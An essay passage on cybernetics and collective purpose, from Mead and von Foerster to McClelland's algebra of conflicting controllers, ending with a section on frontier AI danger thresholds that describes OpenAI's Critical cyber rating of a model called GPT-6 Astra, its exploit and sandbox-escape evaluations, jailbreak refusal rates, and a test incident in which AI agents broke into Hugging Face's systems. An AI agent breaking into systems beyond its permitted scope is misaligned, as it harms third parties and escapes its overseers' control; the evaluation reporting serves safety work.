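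Beer had faced a version of her problem in Chile. His first model of the economy included only assets that somebody owned, such as factories and mines. It treated neighbourhoods as part of the environment, where goods were demanded and received, although residents were already pursuing purposes of their own. During 1972, and especially around the October strike, residents organised councils to supervise local supplies, and some councils began to connect producers directly with consumers. Seeing this, Beer decided that he had left out a level. He redrew the model so that communities and the new distribution system stood beside industry as parts of System One, each with its own management.

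## Second-order cybernetics and the observer's own purpose

In 1967, in Gaithersburg, Maryland, the anthropologist Margaret Mead asked the people founding the American Society for Cybernetics to apply cybernetics to their own organisation. Deutsch had applied it to governments, and Beer would soon apply it to Chile's factories.

She had made the same suggestion in Atlanta in December 1955, at a meeting to found what became the Society for General Systems Research. Sweeting (2025), in *Planning Organizations in Relation to Their Purposes*, quotes her complaint that the founders were going through a "perfectly stereotyped, conventional, and uninspired rigmarole". She proposed that they use their own theory to work out what kind and size of society they wanted. They laughed and asked whether she meant that they should think about themselves.

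The American Society for Cybernetics (2010) reproduces the questions she raised in 1967. She asked how many members the society wanted and from which groups. She also asked how it would keep its membership from growing steadily older, until young people no longer wanted to join because they couldn't talk to the members, and whether it should plan to close in ten years. She said the founders could set a closing date at the start and extend it later, as they would any contract.

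None of these questions is about purposes, but they are hard to answer without knowing something about what the society is for. A society that advises governments needs different members from one that trains students. Mead made the connection in 1976, when she recalled that her former husband, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, had once proposed to "plan an organization in relation to its purposes". Sweeting looked for the letter and found a likely candidate from 1944, about a programme for teaching anthropology. Bateson's phrase there was "planning an organization for growth", so Mead seems to have added the reference to purposes. Bateson treated the programme's way of thinking as settled and worried that new members, a disturbance in cybernetic terms, might destroy it if they arrived too quickly. Mead wanted newcomers to keep the society alive, even though they might change its purposes.

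Her proposal had little effect at the time, as the American Society for Cybernetics admits in *Context*, its announcement of a later competition for ideas on how to run the society. One reader, a former membership chair, replied that he had automated the annual membership drive. Ranulph Glanville, the society's president from 2009 to 2014, responded more fully. He organised conferences as conversations whose agenda could change as topics arose, and he revised the by-laws in the same way.

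The title of Mead's talk had more influence than her questions. She had left the talk untitled. Heinz von Foerster, who edited the proceedings, couldn't reach her while she was away doing fieldwork, so he called it "Cybernetics of Cybernetics".

### Von Foerster on stating one's own purpose

Von Foerster, an Austrian physicist, founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, where Ashby also worked. *Second-order cybernetics* (Scott, 2021) reports that in 1974 he distinguished the first-order cybernetics of observed systems from the second-order cybernetics of observing systems. He applied the distinction to purposes in a paper of a few pages, reusing Mead's title. It appeared in 1979 in a book that grew out of a conference on communication and control in society.

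Von Foerster wrote that the observer enters the system by stipulating the system's purpose in first-order work, and his own purpose in second-order work. Suppose a consultant studies a hospital. In a first-order study, she might declare that the hospital's purpose is to treat as many patients as possible, and then count as waste an hour that a nurse spends talking to a dying man. In a second-order study, she would have to say what she herself wants, which might be to find the savings that the finance ministry is paying her to find. The nurse and the patient could then say what they want, and neither would have to accept her purpose as the hospital's.

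He concluded that "social cybernetics must be a second-order cybernetics", because anyone who enters a social system should be free to state his own purpose. A thermostat can't object when an engineer says what it is for. The members of a society are observers too, and the person who studies them usually belongs to a society that the results will affect. An analyst who assigns them all a purpose treats them as parts of a machine that somebody else designed.

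The "must" in this argument is moral. A demographer can describe a town's birth rate quite accurately without asking the residents what they are trying to do. She goes wrong only if she infers a purpose from the figure, for example by reporting that the town "needs" more children. Silverman defines second-order systems by their participants' self-reflective awareness, so the town may be one whatever the demographer does. Von Foerster was more concerned with what the researcher owes the residents.

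Von Foerster also warned that if people fail to state their own purposes, somebody else will determine a purpose for them. Tenants who never say what they want from their building are likely to get whatever suits the landlord. But stating a purpose is not enough, since a conscript may say clearly that he wants to go home and still be kept in the army. Von Foerster also worried that if a society doesn't recognise each person's autonomy, people can claim that they only obeyed orders and pass responsibility for their actions to whoever gave the orders.

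Von Foerster's distinction makes it much harder to appeal to a neutral expert. A traffic engineer may say that his model proves a city needs a motorway. The model can forecast how long drivers will queue, but someone chose to count drivers' minutes and leave out the children who would have to cross the road. On von Foerster's view, the engineer is responsible for that choice even if his forecast is correct.

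### Undecidable questions and responsibility

In "Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics", a lecture to family therapists in Paris reprinted in *Understanding Understanding*, von Foerster (2003) argued that we can decide only questions that are in principle undecidable. Whether a large number is divisible by two is decidable, because the rules of arithmetic determine the answer. No such rules determine whether a person stands apart from the universe, watching it through a peephole, or is a part of it whose every action changes it. People can therefore choose their answer, and in his view they are responsible for the choice because nothing compelled it.

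He described two common ways to avoid this responsibility. In a hierarchy, each official can say someone higher up told him to act. A person who claims objectivity can say the facts left no alternative. The traffic engineer uses the second excuse if he says the model chose the motorway.

In logic, "undecidable" describes a statement that a particular set of axioms can neither prove nor disprove. Von Foerster uses the word more loosely, in a sense that fits many choices of reference value. For example, researchers can estimate how many people will die on a road at speed limits of 50 and 30 kilometres an hour, but they have no procedure for calculating how many minutes of everybody's time a life is worth.

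Some answers can still be better than others. The Royal Commission on Capital Punishment couldn't prove that courts ought to pronounce only sentences that prisoners will serve, but it gave reasons for thinking so, and other people could examine them. Von Foerster's account explains why the commissioners were responsible for their recommendation, but it gives them little help in deciding what to recommend.

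His own advice was always to try to act "so as to increase the number of choices". This rules out some abuses, such as a manager hiding alternatives from his staff. It is less useful when one person's choices reduce another's, because counting options does not settle whose matter more. For example, if a council lets drivers park on the pavement, they have more places to leave their cars, but a man in a wheelchair has fewer ways to reach the shops.

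In an interview after the lecture, von Foerster asked what the purpose of "purpose" is. He thought the idea useful because it lets people predict a result without knowing how someone will bring it about. A man ties his shoelaces with slightly different movements every morning, and no physicist could calculate them in advance, but the laces end up tied. This also makes the idea dangerous, since people who look only at the end may excuse any means of reaching it. Von Foerster wanted them to ask instead whether the means justify the end.

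### Pask on systems that can be asked

Von Foerster credited the distinction between the two kinds of stipulation to Gordon Pask, an English cybernetician. In *The Meaning of Cybernetics in the Behavioural Sciences* (1969), Pask argued that cyberneticians needed a broader meaning of "goal" than the one they had taken from thermostats and torpedoes.

He called such machines taciturn systems. A taciturn system has its goal built in, and an observer has to assert what the goal is or discover it by experiment, for instance by moving a sound source and watching whether the torpedo turns. Someone has to rebuild or reset the system to give it a new goal. A language-oriented system can state its goals when asked, and anyone who speaks its language can invite it to adopt new ones.

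Psychology experiments show the difference. An experimenter gets a rat to press a lever by keeping it hungry and rewarding it with food, but she can ask a student to press a key whenever a light comes on. If he agrees, he adopts her goal for half an hour, though he could also refuse or suggest that she test something more interesting. Two people can therefore set a language-oriented system's reference value by talking.

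This is an advance on Deutsch's account, in which messages alter a state's goals without anyone agreeing to them. It also avoids Taylor's difficulty with identifying a machine's goal, because the student can say what his goal is. But people do not always report their own goals accurately. The student may say that he is trying to respond as fast as possible when he is mainly trying to impress the experimenter. A careful investigator would heed Beer's warning about stated purposes and watch what people correct as well as asking them what they want.

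Organisations make this harder because it is not obvious whom to ask. A firm's chairman can answer a question about its goals, but the warehouse staff may give a different answer. Under Pask's distinction, the firm counts as a system that can state its own goals, but the distinction does not specify which of its members speaks for it.

### Glanville on control and purpose

Glanville went further than von Foerster and doubted whether the idea of a goal belongs in second-order cybernetics. *The purpose of second-order cybernetics* (Glanville, 2004) begins with the thermostat. The switch on the wall controls the boiler, as engineers say, but the boiler also controls the switch, which turns on and off because the boiler heats the room. Glanville concluded that control lies between the two, and that "controller" and "controlled" are at best roles.

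The thermostat and the boiler affect each other, but it doesn't follow that they share control equally, because neither can move the dial. In a high-gain loop, moving the dial changes the room's temperature far more than changing the gain does. The reference value enters the loop only at the dial, so whoever can move the dial has a kind of control that the boiler lacks.

Glanville's argument works better for people than for boilers, because people can change what the controller is trying to do. A teacher may start a lesson intending to cover the causes of a war, notice that the class is puzzled about what an alliance is, and spend the hour on that instead. When the people being controlled can talk to the controller, the reference value may itself be part of the circle.

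Glanville's argument about purpose concerns where the observer stands. An observer on the shore sees a ship and a port, notices that the ship keeps correcting its course towards the port, and says that reaching the port is its goal. To say this, she must see the ship and the port as separate from each other and from herself. In second-order cybernetics the observer is inside the system and her observing affects it, so she can't see it from outside. Glanville argued that from inside we can never know whether the system has a goal, and that goal and purpose are therefore characteristics of first-order systems.

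This is partly right. When an economist announces that her country's goal is full employment, she is taking part in its politics, not reporting a fact she has observed from outside. Her announcement may help make the claim true or provoke others to deny it. But "never" is too strong. A sailor on the ship can't see it from the shore, yet he can ask the captain or read the chart. A new member of a parish council can propose moving the Christmas fair, watch who opposes the idea, and learn a good deal about what the council holds steady. Her proposal is a disturbance, so she is running Powers's test from inside. The result may mislead her, as it may mislead an outside observer.

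Von Foerster and Glanville can agree if we distinguish two claims: a participant can say for herself what she wants, but she has no privileged view of the whole system's purpose, or of whether it has one.

### Purposes that observers ascribe

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela argued that living systems have no purposes of their own. They called living systems autopoietic, meaning self-producing. A cell makes the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemical network that makes the molecules. A car factory, by contrast, makes cars and depends on people to build and repair it. In their account, an autopoietic system still holds its own organisation constant, so it resembles a control system whose controlled variable is the system itself.

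Maturana and Varela (1980) argued in *Dispensability of Teleonomy*, a chapter of their book *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, that biologists can explain how living things work without mentioning purposes. When a biologist says that the heart is for pumping blood, she is looking at the heart and the whole animal together and describing how the heart contributes to the animal. The description is useful to her and her students, but the heart would work the same way without it.

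Jonas had drawn the opposite conclusion from an organism's need to keep renewing itself. Maturana and Varela's view has the advantage of needing no evidence about what a cell feels. But Varela eventually moved towards Jonas. In *Life after Kant* (2002), published after his death, he and Andreas Weber argued that an organism has a purpose and a point of view because it continually makes itself.

The earlier position is also awkward for von Foerster, who relied on Maturana's work. *Biology of Cognition* (Maturana, 1970) treats the observer as a living system himself, so whatever applies to living systems applies to him. If the purposes of living systems are only ascribed to them by observers, then a man who states his own purpose is ascribing one to himself. His statement may still affect what he does, just as someone who describes herself as a person who pays her debts may pay them partly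 for that reason. But it means that people can be wrong about their own purposes, and that stating a purpose is partly a decision to be held to it.

On this view, when a minister says that the nation's purpose is greatness, we should ask who is ascribing that purpose to it and what that person wants. Beer, who wrote a preface to the book, argued that social institutions are also autopoietic. A ministry does look like a system that produces itself if its staff write rules that require it to hire more staff. Even if Beer was right, autopoiesis would explain why the ministry persists, but the public would still have to decide whether it should.

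### From many purposes to one

Von Foerster says the participants set the reference value, each stating a purpose and taking responsibility for it. This gives Chilean workers the role that Ulrich thought Beer's model had denied them. But the participants may state many different purposes, while a room has only one temperature and a country has only one rate of income tax.

Suppose three people share an office and sincerely say they want it at 18, 19 and 26 °C. The average is 21 °C, which nobody asked for. A majority vote between pairs of temperatures would probably result in 19 °C, the middle value. If they give priority to whoever suffers most from the cold, they will set the dial much higher. Each method uses everyone's stated preference, but each produces a different reference value. Von Foerster's principle gives no reason to prefer one of them.

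Sometimes voting doesn't produce any answer. Imagine that Mead's society has three members, who disagree about whether it should mainly do research, teach or advise governments. They rank the options as follows:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Research | Teaching | Advice |
| Ben | Teaching | Advice | Research |
| Cara | Advice | Research | Teaching |

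Ann and Cara prefer research to teaching, Ann and Ben prefer teaching to advice, and Ben and Cara prefer advice to research. Whichever the society chooses, two of its three members prefer another option. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. All three members have stated their purposes and have equal votes, yet there is no purpose we could call the society's own.

In practice someone will decide the order of the votes, and the order determines the result. If the chair first puts research against teaching, research wins and then loses to advice. If she starts with advice against research, advice wins and then loses to teaching. If she starts with teaching against advice, teaching wins and then loses to research. A chair who knows how the members will vote can therefore choose the society's purpose without stating her own.

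Unequal power makes the difficulty worse. Von Foerster told the therapists in Paris about once watching a session with a family of four through a one-way mirror. He turned off the sound and was fascinated by the gestures, including those of a boy who stopped biting his nails only once. Von Foerster used the story to celebrate language as a dance between partners. But the family couldn't watch him, and the boy had probably not asked to come. The boy could have said that his purpose was to go home, and his parents and the therapist could have overruled him.

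Von Foerster's defenders can reply that a good therapist would notice this and ask the boy what he wanted. Many would, but that depends on their conscience or professional rules, and the boy cannot make them ask. Sweeting finds Mead's proposal broader and more practical than von Foerster's later focus on individual cognition and observation. Mead had asked which groups a society should draw its members from, and therefore who would be present to state a purpose.

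Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar who heard Mead speak in 1967, took a similar lesson from her talk. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Oral History of Klaus Krippendorff* (2023) records that he traced his view that people construct the social world together back to the talk. In Sweeting's account, he understood Mead to be calling on cyberneticians to take responsibility for how their systems were changing society. This goes beyond stating a purpose, since an engineer may state an admirable purpose and still build something that harms people who had no chance to state their own.

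### Conversation, agreement and participation

Pask's theory of conversation offers the most promising way to get from many purposes to one. As Glanville explains it, each listener builds an understanding of what the speaker said, rather than receiving the meaning directly, and offers it back. The speaker compares it with what he meant and corrects it. The error signal in this loop is the difference between what the speaker meant and what the listener seems to have understood.

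Such a conversation can dissolve a conflict. For example, one person may want a shared office at 19 °C while another wants it at 26 °C. The second may turn out to sit under a draughty window and want 26 °C because he is shivering. If he moved his desk, he would stop shivering at 20 °C. Neither a vote nor Beer's satisfaction meter would have revealed his reason.

But conversation corrects misunderstandings, and people who understand each other perfectly can still want different things. A tenant and her landlord both know that he wants a higher rent and she wants a lower one. They might compromise, but the terms will depend largely on how easily he can find another tenant and she can find another flat.

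A group could require every member to accept a reference value before adopting it. This gives each member the protection von Foerster wanted against having a purpose imposed on them. It also gives each member a veto, which most helps those who prefer the current state. If the heating is at 18 °C and one person is happy with that, he can refuse every proposal to change it, even if his colleagues are cold.

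People who can't agree on a purpose may still agree on a procedure. The three members of the society could take turns choosing its main activity for a year. Ann would accept Ben's year of teaching because she had accepted the rota. This is the best second-order reply to the problem of combining purposes, because the participants themselves choose the rule for combining them. A procedure still requires some agreement, though less than a common purpose does. Members who expect to lose under a rota may hold out for a vote, and a powerful member may refuse to join any scheme that treats him as an equal.

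Designing for participation is a direct attempt to deal with power. At Glanville's conferences, members could change the topics as they went along, instead of listening to papers that a committee had chosen. Sweeting calls the experience both frustrating and exciting, and thinks it demonstrated cybernetic principles much better than lectures would have. The conferences are evidence that a group can revise its own aims while it works. But the members had chosen to come, shared an interest in cybernetics, and could leave if they disliked the format. The president had also chosen that format before they arrived.

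A city that copied him would find it harder to decide whom to invite. An open meeting about a new tram line will attract retired residents and shopkeepers more readily than cleaners who work at night. The organisers can pay people to attend, provide childcare or choose participants by lot, and each of these includes people who would otherwise have no say. The council must then decide whether to follow the meeting's recommendations. If it isn't bound by them, it can ignore the purposes the participants stated.

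People keep acting even when they have not reached an agreement. Tenants who share a boiler but can't agree on a temperature will keep turning the dial, opening windows and plugging in their own heaters. The building will still settle at some temperature, possibly one that none of them asked for.

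## When several controllers share one variable

Kent McClelland, a sociologist at Grinnell College, studied what happens when several people try to control the same variable at once, as tenants do when they keep turning the same dial. In his simulations, the variable can stay at a value nobody chose, even while the controllers work harder and harder against one another.

McClelland (2006), in *Understanding Collective Control Processes*, complained that sociologists often describe people as controlling resources or other people but have rarely asked how control works. Marxist writers on class, for example, tended to equate control with domination. McClelland took his own answer from Powers, who theorized that people act to bring their perceptions to reference values. He applied this idea to groups in several articles listed in Grinnell College's *Kent McClelland*, including "Perceptual Control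 and Social Power" (1994) and "Collective Control of Perception: Constructing Order from Conflict" (2004).

### McClelland's two controllers

Powers defined conflict in 1973 as an encounter between two control systems that act on the same quantity with different reference levels. *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013) reproduces his example of two people who arrive at opposite sides of a swinging door at the same time. Neither can correct his own error without increasing the other's, so both push harder. Powers added that better control systems make the conflict more violent and disabling.

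McClelland demonstrated such a conflict in 1993 at a meeting of the Control Systems Group, a society of researchers who followed Powers. The psychologist Martin Taylor (not the Taylor who criticised the torpedo) describes the result in *Powers of Perceptual Control* (2023). Two controllers with different reference values acted on one variable, and neither could bring the variable to its own reference value. But the variable would have resisted a push, as if one controller were holding it somewhere between the two reference values. The gain of this apparent controller was the sum of the two real gains.

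McClelland's controllers also had integrating outputs, so each kept increasing its effort as long as it had any error. Suppose Ruth and Sam share an office, and each has a machine that can heat or cool it. Ruth wants 18 °C and Sam wants 24 °C. Every minute, Ruth's machine changes its output by one degree for each degree of error, and Sam's by two. At 22 °C the room is four degrees too warm for Ruth and two degrees too cold for Sam, so her machine adds four degrees of cooling a minute and his adds four degrees of heating. The temperature stays the same, but after an hour each machine has increased its output by 240 degrees.

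This cannot go on for long, because every real machine has a maximum output. If Ruth's machine reaches its maximum first, Sam's will keep increasing its output until the office is at 24 °C. Taylor reports the same result in the demonstration, where the stronger controller then held the variable as though the weaker one were not there.

The Western Front in the First World War is a rough historical parallel. From the end of 1914 until early 1917, the line rarely moved more than a few miles, although both sides kept bringing up more men and shells. The front would have looked peaceful on a map, even though neither high command wanted the line where it was.

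### Deriving the virtual reference value

The algebra is simpler if each output is just proportional to the error, as it was for the single thermostat. Let r₁ and G₁ be Ruth's reference value and gain, and r₂ and G₂ be Sam's. Their machines put out

o₁ = G₁(r₁ − q) and o₂ = G₂(r₂ − q),

and the temperature is q = o₁ + o₂ + d, where d is again what the temperature would be with both machines off. Substituting the outputs and collecting the terms in q gives

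q = (G₁r₁ + G₂r₂ + d)/(1 + G₁ + G₂).

The equation for a single thermostat was q = (Gr + d)/(1 + G). The two equations are the same if

G = G₁ + G₂ and r = (G₁r₁ + G₂r₂)/(G₁ + G₂).

This last r is the virtual reference value, where the variable settles as if a single controller were keeping it there. It is the average of the controllers' reference values, weighted by gain, and adding more controllers only adds terms to the sums.

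In an invented example, Ruth has a gain of 50 and Sam has a gain of 100. The virtual reference value is (900 + 2,400)/150, or 22 °C, which neither of them wants. If the office would be at 0 °C without their machines, it settles at 3,300/151, or about 21.9 °C. Ruth's machine puts out about −193 degrees and Sam's about +215, which largely cancel to leave the roughly 22 degrees of heating the office needs. No office machine could produce that much heating or cooling, so in a real office at least one machine would reach its limit long before this point.

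The conflict makes the temperature steadier. If the weather turns ten degrees milder, the office warms by 0.07 degrees, compared with 0.10 if Sam controlled it alone. If both double their gains, the temperature changes by less than a tenth of a degree, but each machine works about twice as hard. This is the arithmetic behind Powers's remark about better control systems.

### Gain as a form of power

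Suppose the landlord installs a set of automatic heaters with a combined gain of 850 and a reference value of 30 °C. The virtual reference value rises to 28,800/1,000, or 28.8 °C, although Ruth and Sam have not changed their own reference values.

| | Reference value | Gain | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 18 | 50 | −193 | −539 |
| Sam | 24 | 100 | +215 | −477 |
| Landlord's heaters | 30 | 850 | none | +1,044 |
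| Temperature of the office | | | 21.9 | 28.8 |

Sam used to heat the office while Ruth cooled it, but now he helps her cool it because the temperature has risen above his target of 24 °C. Someone who inferred his target from what his machine was doing would wrongly think it had changed.

If the three parties had voted, with one vote each, the middle value of 24 °C would have won, and equal gains would have produced the same temperature. With unequal gains, each party's influence is its share of the total gain. Ruth still has her dial, but turning it by ten degrees now changes the office temperature by only half a degree, compared with 3.3 degrees before the landlord's installation.

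If the landlord's heaters are automated, nobody may have decided that the office should be hot. Seventeen machines with a gain of 50 each could all have left the factory set to 30 °C. Buying more would raise their share of the gain further, and buying machines is usually easier than recruiting colleagues. Whoever can reset them all has 85 per cent of the influence over the temperature, perhaps without knowing it. But this depends on the machines having the same setting. If their reference values were scattered around an average of 21 °C, the virtual value would be about 21.2 °C, and most of their output would go into opposing one another.

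McClelland based his account of social power on the fact that people can combine their gains in the same way. A leader who gets many others to adopt the same reference value can draw on their gains too. To bring the office from 22 to 20 °C against Sam, Ruth would need a total gain of 200, so she would have to find three colleagues as determined as she is. On this account, a general is powerful because thousands of soldiers act on the reference values he gives them, and he loses that power when they stop.

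People can agree on a slogan and still have different reference values. In an email discussion printed as *Conflict, Belief, Standards* (1993), Powers used the example of "helping the poor". Democrats might mean giving poor people money and services, while Republicans might mean teaching them self-reliance. Even people who perceive help the same way may differ over how much is enough. A party leader can therefore win everyone's support for a phrase while the members still work toward different goals.

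Powers (1993) also suggested a less direct source of power in *On Kent McClelland's paper about social power*, his response to McClelland's 1994 article. He pointed out that people often act through arrangements that others have made, which he called contingencies. A driver can go only where somebody has built a road, and a customer can get a bagel only by paying for it. These arrangements determine which actions will work, but they do not make anyone want to drive or eat. McClelland agreed, and added that people who arrange contingencies are more powerful than people who are only subject to them. Anyone may use an interstate highway, for example, but only in a motor vehicle.

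In the office, the landlord could use this kind of power without taking away Ruth's dial or arguing with her about the temperature, by fitting a baffle that halved the effect of her machine. Her effective gain would fall from 50 to 25, and the virtual reference value in her contest with Sam would rise from 22 to 22.8 °C.

McClelland noted that many social contingencies, such as the colours people wear to funerals, are older than anyone alive. Children may think they are part of the natural order. In his 2020 handbook chapter, which Taylor quotes at length, he described most work as creating or maintaining stable conditions through which other people can act. Builders and teachers create them, janitors and software engineers keep them from decaying, and governments try to prevent disturbances that would make everyone else's work harder. Power over a shared variable can therefore come from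 humble work, though the people who do it seldom decide which conditions to maintain.

### Taylor's giant virtual controller

Taylor calls the apparent controller a "giant virtual controller" and extends the idea to groups whose members act only now and then. He imagines players around a large, slippery table, throwing pebbles at a puck. Each throw nudges the puck slightly, in a direction the thrower cannot precisely choose. If all the players have the same target and throw only when a hit is likely to help, the puck moves towards that target, fairly smoothly if there are many players. If their targets differ slightly, the puck moves towards the average target and jitters around it. When Taylor divides the players into two teams with targets far apart, the puck still settles near the overall average, where no player wants it.

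He also gives people tolerance zones, within which they do not act. A group whose members want slightly different things can then settle on a value that everybody accepts, and no one has to keep trying to change it. Taylor applies this to party policy. Extremists usually have little effect, but if they move the policy outside what most members will tolerate, resistance rises steeply, unless the party splits.

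Language is the best example of a collective value that nobody set. Taylor imagines a newcomer, Norman, learning to pronounce a word. Only some listeners understand him at first, so he tries different pronunciations until nearly everyone does. He has then reached a norm, although none of the listeners set it and each has a slightly different idea of it.

People learning a language rarely get into a contest like Ruth and Sam's, because they change their own reference values. Taylor calls this collaborative control and explains it by a wish to belong. For example, a newcomer to a club notices that the members treat her as odd, and copies their manners until they no longer do. In what he calls coordinated control, the members of a group accept a reference value from a leader, who sets the value in the ordinary sense for as long as they accept it.

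### One variable and fixed preferences

The office example assumes that Ruth and Sam are trying to control exactly the same thing. *Multidimensional Control* (2003) describes a simulation in which many controllers share an environment of many variables, and each perceives its own random mixture of them. Each controller can keep its perception close to its own reference value independently of the others, so they do not need to fight. With two variables, for example, one controller can hold x + y at 10 while another holds x − y at 2, because x = 6 and y = 4 satisfies both. A third controller would usually conflict with them, since two variables cannot generally meet three separate requirements. Politicians use the extra room that more variables provide when they add an issue to a negotiation so that each side can get what it cares about most.

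Taylor adds that people who seem to be controlling one variable may perceive it slightly differently. If one person controls x + y and another controls 1.2x + 0.8y, an experimenter might conclude that the pair are controlling 1.1x + 0.9y. In that case nobody chose the controlled variable either.

The derivation also treats everyone's reference value as fixed, but people can misstate theirs. If Ruth sets her dial to 6 °C, the virtual reference value falls from 22 to 18 °C, the temperature she actually wants. Sam can raise it to 24 °C by setting his dial to 33 °C, and the contest escalates again. Voting discourages such misstatement. If three people vote and the middle value wins, the person who prefers the lowest temperature gains nothing by naming an even lower one.

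The model also leaves out argument. If Ruth persuaded Sam to accept 19 °C, the equation could include his new reference value but not his reason for changing it. Explaining the change would also require something like Vickers's account of judgement.

Gain is also hard to measure outside a simulation. Suppose a union asks for a rise of 8 per cent, the employer offers 2, and they settle on 4. Saying that the employer had twice the union's gain only redescribes this result, because some ratio of gains would fit any settlement between 2 and 8. To explain the settlement, a researcher would have to predict it from gains measured separately, perhaps by how strongly each side had reacted to small changes in earlier years.

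### What the evidence supports

Most of the support comes from simulations. The International Association for Perceptual Control Theory offers a demonstration in which each circle on a screen is programmed to approach a target and keep its distance from other circles. Changing the settings produces anything from a duckling following its parent to the movement of a large crowd. Clark McPhail, Powers and Charles Tucker published similar simulations in 1992. These simulations make it plausible that crowds can form patterns without a plan, but other simple rules can also produce lifelike crowds. The demonstration also does not test what happens when people want different values of one variable, because each circle controls its own position.

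McClelland (2014), in *Cycles of Conflict*, offered a computational model as an alternative to the sociologist Randall Collins's theory of how violence escalates. He objected that Collins relied heavily on positive feedback without specifying it mathematically. The objection is fair, and a runnable model is easier to criticise than a metaphor. But a simulation can show only that its assumptions lead to escalation, not that real conflicts escalate for the same reason.

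A more direct test would give two people different targets for one variable, such as the position of a lever. The experimenter would first measure each person's gain (how strongly they react to an error) when working alone, then calculate the gain-weighted average of the two targets and see whether the lever settled there.

Perceptual control theory, the underlying theory of behaviour, is controversial. An article in The Psychologist asked whether it could be a scientific revolution or was a hollow idea with a cult-like following. Whatever the answer, the algebra of the virtual reference value holds for any controllers that respond in proportion to their errors. How far people in an office or a parliament respond that way is an empirical question.

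### An equilibrium or a goal

Taylor adds an observer called Dee to his table. She can move the puck but does not know what the players are thinking. Wherever she puts it, it returns to the same place. To test whether the table is shaped like a bowl, she hides the pebbles, and the puck then stays where she leaves it. It also stays when she covers the table with fog, so the players must need to see it. Dee reasonably concludes that somebody, whom she names Con, wants the puck in that place and uses the players as his eyes and muscles, but Con does not exist.

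This is a good reason to call the virtual reference value an equilibrium. Unlike a marble at rest in a bowl, the variable stays there only because people sense it and work to keep it steady. But nobody in Ruth and Sam's office compares the temperature with 22 °C or would be pleased to reach it.

Taylor's strong reply is that a person's own perceptions may be just as virtual. In Powers's theory, a perception is the combined firing of many nerve cells, and no single cell carries it. If a goal must have one location, people may not have goals either.

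Dee could tell many of these cases apart by removing some of the players. If one person who wants 22 °C runs both machines in the office and Ruth's machine breaks down, he uses the other, and the temperature stays at about 21.8 °C. But if Ruth and Sam are in conflict and her machine breaks down, the office warms to 23.8 °C and stays there. A brain that has lost a few cells usually behaves like the single owner, as does a large group whose members want nearly the same thing. If a hundred equally determined people want temperatures between 21 and 23 °C, with an average of 22, losing any one of them shifts the virtual value by about a hundredth of a degree. We can reasonably say that such a group has a goal of about 22 °C, but saying so of Ruth and Sam would be misleading.

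Ruth and Sam could make 22 °C their goal by agreeing on it. If both set their dials to 22, the office would settle at exactly the same temperature as before, but they would use much less electricity, because their machines would put out about 7 and 15 degrees of heating instead of −193 and +215. They may still refuse, because each hopes the other's machine will reach its limit first.

Some collective results are not even virtual reference values. Taylor's example is climate change. People burn fuel to travel or keep warm, and the planet warms as a side effect that presumably nobody intends. It would be a mistake to infer from the rising temperature that humanity is aiming for a hotter planet.

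Neither Ruth nor Sam set the temperature of 22 °C, but either can change it while they are still fighting. If Sam lowers his dial by three degrees, the office cools by two. Nobody proposed 22 °C, so neither has had any reason to ask whether it is a good temperature for the office.

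## Who sets the danger thresholds for frontier AI

A danger threshold is a stated level of AI capability or risk at which a developer or government must act. Somebody wrote down each threshold for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, whereas nobody proposed the 22 °C at which Ruth and Sam's office settled. For each one, we can therefore find out who set it, who measures, who acts on the result and who can change the threshold. These questions have clear answers for New Zealand's inflation target, which makes it a useful comparison.

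### New Zealand's inflation target

In March 1990 the governor of the Reserve Bank of New Zealand and the finance minister agreed that the Bank would bring inflation down to between 0 and 2 per cent. According to the Bank's *History of the Remit and policy targets agreement*, the range became 0 to 3 per cent in 1996 and 1 to 3 per cent in 2002, with an explicit focus on the 2 per cent midpoint from 2012. In 2018 the government told the Bank to support employment as well, and in December 2023 a new government removed that duty.

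Politics drove some of these changes. In Croaking Cassandra's *Raising the inflation target….in 2002* (2016), a former Reserve Bank official recalls that the 1996 range came out of a coalition deal, which the Bank accepted but had not sought.

The 2002 agreement, reproduced in Scoop's *New Reserve Bank Policy Targets Agreement*, defines the inflation target by a price index that Statistics New Zealand publishes. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand sets interest rates to meet the target, but the finance minister has the final say on changing it, as the Bank's chairman acknowledged in the Bank's *Remit Review Advice*.

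In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*, the economists Debelle and Fischer (1994) distinguished goal independence, a central bank's freedom to choose the final goals of monetary policy, from instrument independence, its freedom to choose the means. New Zealand's central bank had instrument independence but no goal independence. Debelle and Fischer approved of this arrangement because keeping inflation steadier can make a country's recessions longer and deeper, and they didn't want a bank to make that trade-off while isolated from political pressure.

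In practice the division is less clear, because the range left the Bank a small choice of goal. The Bank was already aiming for 2 per cent before the 2012 agreement mentioned that figure.

### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. It defines High capability as enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as enough to open new ones. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before a High model is released, and for a Critical model it requires them during development too.

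OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out such abilities in a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had them. No earlier OpenAI model had received this rating.

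Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws. In an expert-led assessment, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the host computer. This is fairly good evidence that Astra crossed the Critical threshold, although it comes from the company that sells the model, and a Critical rating also advertises the model's skill.

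OpenAI then had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough for release. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests meant to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps modelled on a July incident in which its agents, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went for the traps in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none.

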